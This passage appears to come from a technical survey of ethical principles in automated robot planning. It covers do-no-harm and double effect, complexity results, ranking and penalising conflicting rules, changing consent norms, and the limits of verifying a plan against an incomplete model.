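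The do-no-instrumental-harm principle distinguishes pulling the switch from pushing the man. If we delete the man's death from the switch case, the trolley still goes down the side track and the five still live, so his death is only a side effect. If we delete "dead on the track" from the effects of pushing, the man is still on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means of saving them.

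Many people think pulling the lever is acceptable and pushing the man is not. Three of the principles lead to the same judgments, but for different reasons, as Lindner and colleagues stress in the 2018 workshop version of their paper. The deontological principle forbids the push only because the modeller gave pushing a value of −1. If the value were 0, that principle would permit the push, while double effect would still forbid it under condition 4.

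Condition 4 also depends on a modelling choice. The model has a single fact for "dead on the track", so deleting it returns the man to the bridge. If the model instead had one fact for where he is and another for whether he is alive, one could delete his death and leave him on the track, where he would still stop the trolley. His death would then be a side effect, and do-no-instrumental-harm would permit the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because it is hard to say when a harm is too close to the means to count as separate from it.

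### Skipping parts of a plan

The do-no-harm test is counterfactual, meaning it depends on what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. The checker skips some of the plan's actions and simulates the rest, also skipping any that are no longer possible. For example, a robot that never entered the bedroom cannot hand over the tablet there.

Suppose "privacy breached" has a value of −1. Plan A (enter, hand over) ends with this fact true, and skipping "enter" would prevent it, so the plan is impermissible. Plan B (knock and wait, enter, hand over) ends with no bad fact, so it passes. Skipping the knock would lead to a breach, but the test applies only to harms that remain when the full plan ends.

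Suppose the robot leaves both a trolley and a bucket in the dark corridor, and either would trip the resident. Only skipping both actions prevents the fall, so it would not be enough to test the plan by skipping one action at a time.

Comparing the plan with doing nothing would not be enough either. Lindner and colleagues consider a plan that removes a harm and then reintroduces it. For example, a robot might mop up a puddle and later spill water in the same place. The floor is wet at the end, as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot had skipped only the spill, the floor would be dry, so the plan is impermissible. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb condition would allow the plan because the floor was wet at the start.

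The checker may therefore have to try every subset of the actions. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets, so a plan with 20 actions has 1,048,576.

Counterfactual comparisons can also fail to rank several options consistently. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three tuberculosis treatments where B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. The invented figures below, in months of illness for three equally common types of patient, show how this can happen.

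| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two of the three types do worse on A than they would on B, two do worse on B than on C, and two do worse on C than on A. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities, which cannot produce a circular ranking like this one. Here, all three treatments would tie at an average of two months. The do-no-harm principle avoids the problem because it judges whether each plan is permissible and does not rank the plans. A designer who used counterfactual harm to choose the best of three plans could still get a circular ranking.

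### When a harm is a means

Defining a means is harder than it looks. In the 2018 version, Lindner and colleagues criticise an earlier definition, under which an effect is a means to a later effect if any action before the later effect needed it. They imagine a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers afterwards, so Bob's wish would count as a means to Alice's tea. Their counterfactual definition avoids this mistake because Alice would still have got her tea if the announcement had not made Bob want any.

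This definition also has to cover deleting an effect from any subset of the places where it occurs. Suppose a robot switches on an electric light and lights a candle so that an object is visible. Either is enough, so the object stays visible if the illumination is deleted from only one action. Deleting it from both leaves the object in the dark, which shows that illumination was a means.

Deleting every occurrence of the effect at once fails for a button that turns a light on and off. If the robot presses it twice, the light ends as it began, so deleting both presses changes nothing, even though deleting just one would change the result.

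A plan can pass do-no-harm but fail do-no-instrumental-harm, even though the second principle seems more lenient. Lindner and colleagues construct an abstract counterexample, which one can picture as a lamp that comes on at eight o'clock if a switch and a noisy fan are both on or both off. Both are off at first. The goal is to have the lamp on, and the noise is a harm. The robot turns on both the switch and the fan in a single action. The lamp comes on at eight, when a timer would have started the fan anyway.

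If the robot had done nothing, the lamp and the fan would both have come on at eight, and the noise would have happened anyway, so the plan passes do-no-harm. But if the action had turned on only the switch, the switch and the fan would not have matched and the lamp would have stayed off. The noise is therefore a means, and the plan fails do-no-instrumental-harm. The example is contrived, but it shows that a system has to check the two principles separately.

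### How hard the tests are

Lindner and colleagues prove how difficult it is, in the worst case, to check a given plan against each principle.

| Principle | Complexity of checking a plan | What the checker may have to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Polynomial | Each action in the plan, once |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete | Every subset of the plan's actions or effects |
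| Utilitarian, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Every other plan |

A polynomial running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For the deontological test, the running time grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A proof that a plan fails do-no-harm names a bad fact and a set of actions to skip, and one simulation confirms that the harm disappears without those actions. A "yes" answer is a claim about every subset of the plan's actions, so it has no obvious short proof. A co-NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in co-NP, and known methods for solving such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

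The Asimovian test is as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution at all, which is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If an unachieved goal counts as a harm, the test forbids doing nothing exactly when some plan would achieve the goal, so applying the test to doing nothing also determines whether a solution exists.

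The proof for do-no-harm turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a plan. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "x or y or not z". In the corresponding plan, a harm is present from the start.

1. For each variable, one action makes it true. Skipping the action leaves the variable false, so each way of skipping these actions is a choice of values.
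2. For each clause, one action records whether the choice satisfies it.
3. The next action removes the harm if the choice satisfies every clause.
4. The last action brings the harm back.

The full plan ends in harm. To avoid it, the robot would have to skip the last action and also skip the right actions in step 1. This is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for do-no-harm would also be a fast way to solve every such puzzle. (In the printed proof, the action in step 3 causes the harm instead of removing it. This must be a slip, because the harm could then never disappear.)

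These results describe the worst case, and many plans are much easier to check. If a plan ends with no bad fact, it passes do-no-harm at once. If doing nothing would have avoided one of its bad facts, it fails at once. The checker has to work through the subsets only if the plan ends with bad facts that would all have happened anyway. Each extra action doubles the number of subsets, so a plan with 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion.

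### Beneficence depends on the alternatives

A simple prohibition, such as the bedroom rule, concerns only the plan itself, while beneficence also concerns what else the robot could have done. Suppose a plan to deliver the tablet is the best one available, and a developer then adds an action for fetching water. The old plan may now be impermissible under the utilitarian principle, although it has not changed. The plan's verdicts under the deontological and do-no-harm principles stay the same.

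In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024) treat a principle as a filter that takes a set of plans and returns the permissible ones. They ask whether the verdict on a plan can change when the other plans in the set change. Of their five principles, only the one they call hedonism gives verdicts that never depend on the other plans. It permits any plan that leaves things better than they were at the start.

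This test of beneficence takes little computation because it compares only two states, but it can give strange results. In their example, a robot is in a burning building full of employees, all of them unhurt so far. If the value of a state is the number of unhurt employees, no plan can improve on the initial state, so even an immediate evacuation is impermissible under hedonism. It would be better to compare the plan's outcome with what would happen if the robot did nothing, but the hedonist test uses only the initial state for comparison.

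The verdict also depends on which alternatives count. Limarga and colleagues' version of the Asimovian principle, called harm avoidance, permits a harm if every plan that reaches the goal leads to it. In the trolley cases, the goal is to save the five, and the only way to do that is to pull the lever in one case and push the man in the other. Harm avoidance would therefore permit both actions. The Asimovian principle forbids both because, under it, doing nothing also counts as an alternative.

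Harm avoidance can still rule out every plan. If the fire robot evacuates people first, the building suffers more damage, and if it puts out the fire first, people get hurt. When both outcomes count as equally important harms, no plan is permissible, because each harm can be avoided by some plan but no plan avoids both. Only utilitarianism always permits at least one of the plans being compared.

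Finding the best plan in a list of ten takes ten additions, one for each plan. Most of the difficulty is in knowing that the list contains the best possible plan. It therefore often makes sense to include beneficence in the quantity that an optimal planner optimises, as soft goals do, and to test for prohibitions separately.

### Finding a permissible plan

A validator checks a finished plan, but a robot whose plan fails still needs another one. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) compares several ways to generate plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle. They all modify A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the states with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated cost to the goal. Most of Benninger's versions add a harm penalty to this sum. They cannot just discard harmful states, because a later action may undo the harm.

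The test problems are based on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat, which the player can run over, and a railway track, where a crate can cause a crash. In the fourth problem, a crash happens at the first step whatever the player does. The table gives search times in seconds, with a one-hour limit and the same heuristic throughout.

| Approach | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
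|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A*, which ignores harm | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Test all subsets at every state | 0.429 | 0.767 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| The same, but stop at the first avoidable harm | 0.015 | 0.679 | 0.254 | over 3,600 |
| Store and extend the results of earlier subsets | 5.217 | 0.312 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Penalise every bad fact, whoever caused it, and validate finished plans | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.213 | 775 |
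| Search without moral guidance and validate finished plans | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.629 | 809 |

Ordinary A* found plans with 5 actions for problems 3 and 4, but they killed the cat. The shortest permissible plans that any method found had 22 actions, which have 4,194,304 subsets. In problem 3, the permissible plan ends with no bad fact, so the validator can accept it immediately. In problem 4, the crash is a bad fact in almost every state, so the validator has to confirm that no subset would have prevented it.

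Only the two approaches that leave the full test until the end solved all four problems. The unguided search examined 5,619 finished plans for problem 4, but it could reject the bad ones quickly because doing nothing would have spared the cat. Benninger points out that other principles may not allow this shortcut. Four small puzzles of one type are also weak evidence of how the methods would perform in a care home.

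Benninger found that a verdict can depend on how the modeller writes the actions. In one puzzle, a crate starts on the track. The player moves right twice and pushes another crate upwards onto its target, and the train then hits the first crate. If the player skipped the first move, the same upward push would clear the first crate from the track, so the plan should fail do-no-harm. But if the modeller writes the second move as "move from square 2 to square 3", the player can't make it after skipping the first. The checker therefore misses the better outcome and permits the plan. Writing the action as "move right" fixes this, but increased the time to prepare the problem from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds, so Benninger ran the main tests with the original wording.

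The example also raises a doubt about the definition. The player did not put the crate on the track, and doing nothing would have led to the same crash. The plan fails the ethical test because leaving out one step would have prevented the crash by accident. Many people would say that the player failed to prevent the harm but did not cause it.

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) instead compile each principle into the planning problem, so that an ordinary planner can return only permissible plans. For the deontological principle, they delete every bad action. For do-no-harm, they add a marker for each bad fact. The marker becomes true when an action produces the fact and false when an action removes it, and the new goal requires that no bad fact be true at the end while its marker is also true.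 They state that every plan for the rewritten problem is permissible, and that if the rewritten problem has no plan, the original has no permissible one.

This version of do-no-harm does not need the subsets because it uses a simpler definition of causing harm, in which the harm must be a direct effect of some action in the plan. It would miss the fall in the corridor, since neither parking a trolley nor switching off a light has "resident falls" as an effect. It would also permit pulling the lever in the 2019 switch model, where the action moves only the lever and a timed event kills the man. Krarup and colleagues' own trolley model has no timed events and lists the death as an effect of pulling the lever. To use their method, a modeller must likewise list every indirect harm as an effect of an action.

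Their method for utilitarianism shows why comparing a plan with its alternatives takes a lot of computation. A planner tries to reach each combination of facts, from the most valuable to the least, and the method stops at the first one the planner can reach. Twenty facts can form more than a million combinations.

Klassen and colleagues' planner also considers what happens after the plan ends, but only for a given list of goals. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses, which blocks a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can clean at most three squares. In the compiled problem, the planner first gets the truck to the factory, then tries to achieve each animal's goals from the resulting state and adds a penalty for each goal it gives up. The direct route blocks three of the animals' goals, and the best plan blocks one. Finding the best plan took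 38 seconds, compared with half a second for a plan that ignored the animals.

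## Ranking rules that conflict

A test that only permits or forbids plans does not help when it forbids all of them, as the Asimovian principle does in both trolley cases. The robot will still do something, even if it only stays still, so its designers need a way to choose between plans that each break a rule.

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues define a moral conflict as a situation in which no plan of any length satisfies all of a robot's values. A value here is a statement that a plan either satisfies or breaks, so the definition also covers ethical rules. Two rules can conflict in some situations but not others. For example, "do not enter while the resident is undressed" and "do not delay urgent medicine" conflict only when an undressed resident urgently needs medicine.

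Other conflicts arise no matter where the robot starts. If its wheels squeak, it cannot visit both the kitchen and the bedroom without making a noise. Grandi and colleagues call this a physical conflict, and oiling the wheels would resolve it. The rules "the door is always open" and "the door is always closed" are in logical conflict whatever the robot can do, so somebody has to rewrite one of them. Ranking is most useful for conflicts like the one over urgent medicine, where both rules are reasonable and conflict only because of the situation.

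One can test for a conflict by joining all the values into a single goal and using a planner to check whether any plan reaches it. Grandi and colleagues prove that this test is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning.

### An emergency at the bedroom door

Suppose the resident is undressed and urgently needs the tablet, and that knocking and waiting counts as a delay. Plan A (enter, hand over the tablet) breaks the bedroom rule, and plan B (knock and wait, enter, hand over the tablet) breaks the rule against delay. Doing nothing would also delay the medicine. A designer who uses penalties might set them at 4 for the intrusion and 6 for the delay.

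| Plan | Action costs | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 for intrusion | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 for delay | 11 |

The robot enters, which seems right. But 3 of the 5 points separating the plans come from the ordinary cost of knocking, and only 2 come from the penalties. If the home decided that intrusion was worse than delay and raised the intrusion penalty to 8, plan A would cost 10 and the robot would still enter. It would knock only if the penalty were above 9.

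With strict levels, or a lexicographic order, the planner compares plans on the most important level first and considers a lower level only if the plans tie on every level above it. It compares action costs last. In the robot example, the robot enters if urgent care ranks above privacy and knocks if the ranking is reversed. No value on a lower level, however large, can outweigh a difference on a higher one.

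Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, describe a short program that compares actions in this way. For each priority level Π, it counts the rules an action *a* violates:

V_Π(a) = the number of rules with priority Π that *a* violates

The program then works down from the highest priority. At the first level where the counts differ, it ranks the action with fewer violations higher. In their illustrative ranking, avoiding serious harm has priority 90 and privacy has 40. Suppose someone needs confidential information in an emergency, and withholding it would cause serious harm. The two options differ at level 90, so the program ranks disclosure higher. Raising privacy to 89 would not change this result, but raising it to 91 would reverse it.

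The emergency exception to the privacy rule follows from the ranking, so nobody had to write it separately. The program still lists privacy as violated. If the rule were instead "do not disclose unless there is an emergency", the program would count it as fully satisfied, and the record would not show that anyone had lost privacy.

If privacy and urgent care were on the same level, plans A and B would tie with one breach each, and the planner would choose entering because of its lower action cost. Drechsler and Plump want the program to report such a tie before anything else breaks it, since an unreported tie-breaker would give "a false impression of ethical certainty". A person can then choose a plan, add a rule or knowingly accept the lower-cost plan.

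### Making a sum behave like a ranking

Most planners that handle costs minimise their sum, so a designer who wants one serious breach to outweigh any number of minor ones has to choose the numbers carefully. Suppose the designer rates each rule from 1 to 5, as users of Principles2Plan do, and uses the ratings directly as penalties. Six level-1 breaches then add up to 6, while one level-5 breach adds only 5. The robot would enter a room where a resident is undressed (level 5) to avoid rolling noisily past six bedrooms (level 1 each).

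Penalties of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prevent this if no plan has more than nine breaches on any level. The worst plan without a level-5 breach then costs

9 × (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000) = 9,999

which is 1 less than a single level-5 breach. More generally, if a plan can have at most *n* breaches on each level, each penalty should be *n* + 1 times the one below it.

Ten level-1 breaches would carry the same total penalty as one level-2 breach, and eleven would carry a larger one. If the planner penalizes each rule at most once, the number of rules on a level limits how many breaches can count. If it penalizes every breach, including repeated breaches of the same rule, a long plan could accumulate enough level-1 breaches to outweigh a level-2 breach.

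The total of a plan's ordinary action costs also has to stay below the smallest penalty. If that total never exceeds 99, dividing each action cost by 100 is enough. With intrusion at level 4 and delay at level 5, plan A costs 1,000.02 and plan B costs 10,000.05. With the two levels swapped, plan A costs 10,000.02 and plan B costs 1,000.05. If the planner accepts only whole numbers, every cost and penalty has to be multiplied by 100. Like any penalties, these work reliably only with an optimal planner.

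Numbers like these are easy to get wrong. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a humanoid robot whose designers encoded Asimov's three laws as negative utilities, with the largest for the first law. Nallur warns that a small change in the code, even a typing error, could reverse the robot's priorities. In the scheme above, leaving one zero off 10,000 would make the gravest breach no worse than one on the level below.

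### Placing the robot's goals among its values

Grandi and colleagues write values in temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually". For example, "G ¬dangerous" requires that nothing dangerous ever happens during the plan. To show why the values need to be ranked in levels, they describe a robot that can satisfy only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open". If the robot only tries to violate as few values as possible, both choices are equally good.

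Within a level, they offer two ways to compare plans. Suppose three residents' privacy is on the same level, and one plan disturbs Ana while another disturbs Ben and Carla. The first method, counting, favours the plan that disturbs only Ana. The second, inclusion, prefers a plan only if it satisfies everything the other plan does and something more. Inclusion never trades Ana's privacy for Ben's and Carla's, but it leaves these two plans unranked, and lower levels cannot then decide between them.

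Their main example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is quick but annoying. Near the operating theatre, the horn is also dangerous. The robot has two levels of values and a set of goals:

```
Level 1:  G ¬dangerous
Level 2:  G ¬annoyed
Goals:    F destination
          F (destination ∧ ¬delayed)
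```

A number called the degree of morality determines where the goals rank relative to the two values. At 3, the goals rank below both values, at 2 between them, and at 1 above both.

| Degree of morality | Ranking | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Danger, annoyance, goals | Ask | Ask |
| 2 | Danger, goals, annoyance | Horn | Ask |
| 1 | Goals, danger, annoyance | Horn | Horn |

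Grandi and colleagues suggest a rank of 2 for an urgent delivery to an operation in progress. They would not allow a rank of 1, so that no delivery can outrank safety.

The name "degree of morality" is a little misleading. A robot that sounds its horn because a patient is bleeding is no less moral than one that waits. The model treats prompt delivery as the robot's own desire, although during an operation it is a duty to the patient. The model also has no rule for lowering the number when a delivery becomes urgent, so somebody has to do it. A designer could instead add the value "blood for an operation in progress arrives without delay" between the two levels and leave the number at 3.

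If the care robot cannot knock and privacy ranks above delivery, it stays in the hall, as it would under a ban. If it cannot knock and delivery ranks higher, it walks in, as it would under a moderate penalty. When it can knock, it does so under either ranking, because plan B satisfies both the goal and the bedroom rule.

Comparing two plans takes polynomial time, since a program only has to simulate each plan and check each value. Deciding whether a better plan exists within a given length is PSPACE-complete, so adding ranked values does not put the problem in a harder class than ordinary planning. The outcome of a comparison is also easy to explain, because when one plan beats another, the reason is always found at a single level. If staff ask why the robot didn't use its horn, they can be told "because it would have annoyed someone", without any arithmetic.

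### Comparing the worst breaches first

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had earlier applied a similar ranking to pilotless aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They consider an aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Another aircraft, with people on board, is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The aircraft's ethical policy ranks four concerns by how bad it is to violate them, with 4 the worst.

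| Route | Concerns at risk | Worst rank | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | 2 | 3 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | 3 | 4 |
| Straight on | Manned aircraft (4) | 4 | 4 |

The program compares the worst violation of each plan and, if these have the same rank, the number of violations at that rank. It therefore has the aircraft turn left. Counting violations alone would have sent the aircraft straight on, since that route has only one. Adding up the ranks also gives left, but if that route were blocked, endangering the person on the right and hitting the manned aircraft would have equal totals, whereas the program's rule would choose the route on the right.

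The designers intended the ranking for emergencies. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air, and it uses the ranking only when it has no such plan or the plan isn't working. Each phase of flight has its own ranking, because the same movement can be harmless in the air and dangerous on the ground.

A ranking can be reversed by accident as easily as a set of weights can. The program printed in the paper for this example numbers the concerns in the reverse of the intended order, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition, these numbers would make "straight on" the most ethical route. This is presumably a slip, since the aircraft turns left in the paper and the next example uses the intended numbering.

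*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) showed that one can formally verify that an autonomous agent chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a test from that project in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. An aircraft has to make an emergency landing in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with power lines or in a field with people in it. The researchers checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it cannot use the empty field. A test like this can also catch a ranking whose numbers are reversed, because someone has stated the right answer independently of the ranking.

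Nallur objects that the 2016 method assumes a single foreseen context and a single applicable plan. The point about plans seems mistaken, since the method exists to choose between them. The point about context has some force. The aircraft can have a ranking for each phase of flight only because people know all the phases in advance, and life in a care home divides into phases less neatly.

### Letting norms vote

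Some norms rank options instead of passing or failing them. In *A Soft Constraint-Based Framework for Ethical Reasoning*, Hosobe and Satoh group such norms into classes, combine the norms within each class by voting, and then compare the classes in strict order.

Their example is a company that sends customers' data to a computer for processing and gets the result back. Each journey can go through node 1, inside the European Union, or node 2, outside it. The company can also choose between two processes, the first of which is less biased. This gives eight options. Two privacy norms, transfer safety and node safety, favour node 1. A performance norm favours node 2 because it is faster, and a fairness norm favours the first process. (Two further privacy norms concern the choice of dataset, which a legal rule has already settled.)

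The voting method is Copeland's rule. It pairs each option with every other option, and each norm votes for the one it ranks higher. An option scores 1 for winning a pair, ½ for a tie and 0 for losing. If all the norms are in one class, the option that uses the first process, and node 1 both ways, beats all seven others and scores 7.

If privacy, fairness and performance are separate classes, the company should use the first process under all six rankings of them, but the route depends on whether privacy ranks above performance. In the three rankings where it does, the data stay in the EU, and in the other three they go through node 2 both ways. If nobody ranks the classes, the method returns both solutions, so a person can see which choice is left.

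Voting doesn't require anyone to decide how much speed a given gain in privacy is worth, but its result depends on how many norms people write. Transfer safety and node safety rank the routes identically in this example, so the same preference gets two votes. If the company deleted one of them and kept the remaining norms in one class, privacy and performance would have one vote each on the route. All four options with the first process would then tie at 5½, and voting would no longer favor keeping the data in the EU. A committee could therefore change the result by splitting a norm in two, perhaps without meaning to. Ranking privacy as a class above performance prevents this, because the number of votes within privacy can't affect its priority over performance.

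### Writing the exceptions out

A ranking of principles resolves a conflict between the same two principles the same way every time. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, argue that this is too crude. In their example, a resident refuses medicine, so respect for autonomy conflicts with preventing harm. Preventing harm should not always take priority, because the harm could be negligible and the violation of autonomy grave. They also reject adding up pros and cons, because the importance of one factor can depend on which others are present.

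Instead, they write rules with exceptions based on how critical and how urgent the medicine is.

| Medicine refused | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Critical and very urgent, such as an inhaler | Administers it and calls for support immediately |
| Critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic | Waits two hours, then administers it and calls for support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Does not administer it, and counts the refusals |
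| Not critical, refused ten times in a row | Calls for support and resets the count |

These distinctions are sensible, but the table doesn't account for whether the resident understands the consequences of refusing. Many people would say that someone who understands them may refuse even critical medicine, and that the robot should then call a nurse and leave the medicine alone. The rules are only an illustration, and Townsend and colleagues leave consulting doctors, nurses and carers to future work. They also acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that people will find every exception.

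The coded rules differ from the English ones. In English, moderately urgent medicine can wait two hours, but the code allows two hours only if urgency is below medium, so the robot has to act within one minute. The code also uses "within" two hours, which would let the robot override the refusal almost at once. Each added exception is another chance to make such mistakes.

Exceptions can also multiply, because each pair of principles might need its own. Drechsler and Plump's illustrative list of eight principles has 28 pairs, whereas a ranking needs only one ordered list. A designer can combine the two approaches by splitting a principle by severity. If "prevent critical harm" ranks above autonomy and "prevent minor harm" ranks below it, the robot insists on the inhaler and accepts the refusal of the vitamin without an "unless" clause. The two-hour wait and the count of refusals still need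 their own rules.

### When people change their minds

Residents' wishes can change after the designers have finished. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who says "Do not share my medical records." After getting married, she says that her husband may know her prescriptions. Neither statement mentions the other, so a program has to work out how they fit together.

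Their method treats sharing as forbidden unless someone has permitted it. It then compares how broad two statements are and, where necessary, which came later:

- **A later, narrower permission adds an exception to a ban.** Karli's husband may know her prescriptions, but her other records stay private.
- **A later ban that covers everything in a permission cancels it.** If Karli repeats "Do not share my medical records," her husband loses access.
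- **In any other overlap, the ban wins, whichever came first.** If Karli says "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking," her husband may not know them.

Olson and colleagues prove that the method never classifies the same act as both permitted and forbidden in the same context. They also built a chatbot that answers questions about its users' likes and dislikes, and tested it on 1,536 artificial dialogues. In one, Plato tells the chatbot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the right answer is "I can't say," because neither statement is narrower than the other. The chatbot answered correctly in every dialogue, which shows that the program implements the method, though the dialogues covered only simple sentences and one kind of action.

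The method would suit consent in a care home. A resident could tell the robot that it may come in during dressing if they have called it, and later withdraw that permission by telling it to stay out whenever they are undressed. The simplified health-privacy norm described earlier had no way to withdraw consent. Favouring bans is also a safe choice for personal information, since the robot can share withheld information later but cannot make anyone forget what it has shared. Favouring bans is less suitable for urgent medicine, where doing nothing can be the greater harm.

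The method has two limitations that matter for ranking. It treats "you must" as "you may", so a robot told that it must inform the children may still not do so. It also handles only one person's wishes at a time. If two residents share a bedroom and one calls the robot in while the other tells it to stay out, the home still needs a rule about whose wishes count for more.

Dennis and Fisher consider systems that learn how their users rank values. They suggest that such a system check each new ranking against standard scenarios and alert someone if the result goes against standard ethics. A care home could keep a short list of cases, such as a fire or a fall, and rerun them whenever a resident's instructions change the rules.

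### Promises and opportunities

A robot may come across someone else who needs help while carrying out its task. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated this conflict with a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid. A user assigned it one of five victims, each of whom it had to reach within 45 time units. The grid had five 4-by-4 hazard zones, and a norm forbade entering them. In one version, entering a zone broke the norm but took no extra time. The table shows how often each type of agent rescued its assigned victim in 1,000 scenarios of this version.

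| Agent | What it does | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Pursues only the assigned victim and ignores the norm | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Also picks up nearby victims if this raises a weighted score | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Pursues only the assigned victim and avoids hazards | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Picks up nearby victims and avoids hazards | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Does the same, but only if it can still save the assigned victim | 81.1% |

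The dutiful agent also saved more people than the utilitarian-deontic one, averaging 1.54 victims per scenario compared with 1.36. Keeping the promise did not reduce total rescues, even though the program allowed the dutiful agent only one extra rescue per mission.

This is weaker evidence against weights than it may appear. The score gives 50 points for a victim on board and subtracts 100 for a death, but the agent calculates it only up to the moment it picks up the nearby victim. The assigned victim usually dies later, so the score doesn't include the 100-point penalty. A weighted sum over the whole mission would include it. The dutiful agent's advantage may therefore come from looking further ahead as much as from respecting promises.

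The amoral agent rescued its assigned victim 100 per cent of the time, but the deontic agent, which obeyed the norm, did so only 81.1 per cent of the time, although crossing a hazard zone took no extra time. The zones cover up to 80 of the 400 squares, or 20 per cent, so most of the victims the deontic agent failed to rescue were probably inside one. A rule that keeps a rescue vehicle out of every hazard also keeps it from reaching the people there, who may need it most.

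### When a small breach outranks a large one

Strict priority is clearly appealing on moral grounds. If honesty ranks above speed, no amount of time saved can justify lying to a resident. Designers also don't have to assign a numerical value to honesty.

The main weakness of a strict ranking is that a trivial difference on a high level overrides everything below it. Suppose urgent care ranks above privacy, and the quickest way to a patient is through a washroom where five people are undressed, while another route takes ten seconds longer. If any delay counts as a breach, the robot intrudes on five people to save ten seconds. With penalties of 4 for each intrusion and 6 for the delay, the intrusions would total 20 and the robot would take the other route, unless the detour added more than 14 to the action costs.

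Dennis and Fisher report a real design error with a similar cause. They gave a smart home the principle of double effect and a model of a fire at night. People being safe was worth +10, and having the lights on was worth −1 because it used electricity. The designers expected the system to turn on the lights and evacuate the house. But people needed light to get out, so turning on the lights was a means of saving them, and the principle forbids using anything bad as a means to something good. The system therefore did not evacuate the house. Adding the two values would have favoured evacuation, since 10 − 1 = 9.

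The system's designers could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect rather than a means. This fixes the model, but a resident who read the original list of values would probably not have noticed the problem. The value of −1 for electricity was reasonable, and it caused a problem only because its size made no difference under the principle.

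A threshold can stop trivial breaches from counting at a high level. If only delays of more than a minute count, the robot avoids the washroom. But the threshold creates a sharp boundary, since a delay of 61 seconds would still justify five intrusions while one of 59 seconds would not count. Adding a lower level for shorter delays softens this a little. Drechsler and Plump, who use a strict order, accept that such an order may be too rigid and mention thresholds, partial orders and context-dependent priorities as possible remedies.

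A few broad levels are probably the best compromise, with penalties or counts to compare breaches within each level. Strict order then applies only where people would refuse any trade, and the planner can still make ordinary trade-offs elsewhere. The designer should assign particular breaches to these levels instead of whole principles. For example, glimpsing someone through a half-open door and sending a photograph of them to a stranger both breach privacy, but they belong on different levels.

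## What a rule misses when the planner's model is incomplete

Even well-encoded and sensibly ranked rules apply only to the planner's model, which is defined by the problem and domain files. If the bedroom rule is an `always` constraint, it guarantees only that the returned plan never leads to a state in which the robot is in the bedroom and "undressed" is true, given the facts in the problem file and the effects in the domain file.

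Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, draw the same boundary for programs that control satellites and vehicles. They prove □B¬bad (the program always believes that nothing bad is happening) and do not try to prove □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens). The proof covers the system's decisions but not their effects in the world.

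The second formula requires the agent to believe that nothing bad is happening. They paraphrase it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is weaker. A robot with no information about the resident never believes that it has walked in on someone undressed, so it could enter and satisfy the paraphrase but not the formula. A classical planner cannot make this distinction because it treats a missing fact as false.

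The guarantee can hold while any of these further claims is false:

- The rule captures the principle.
- The model matches the world.
- The robot carries out the plan as modelled.

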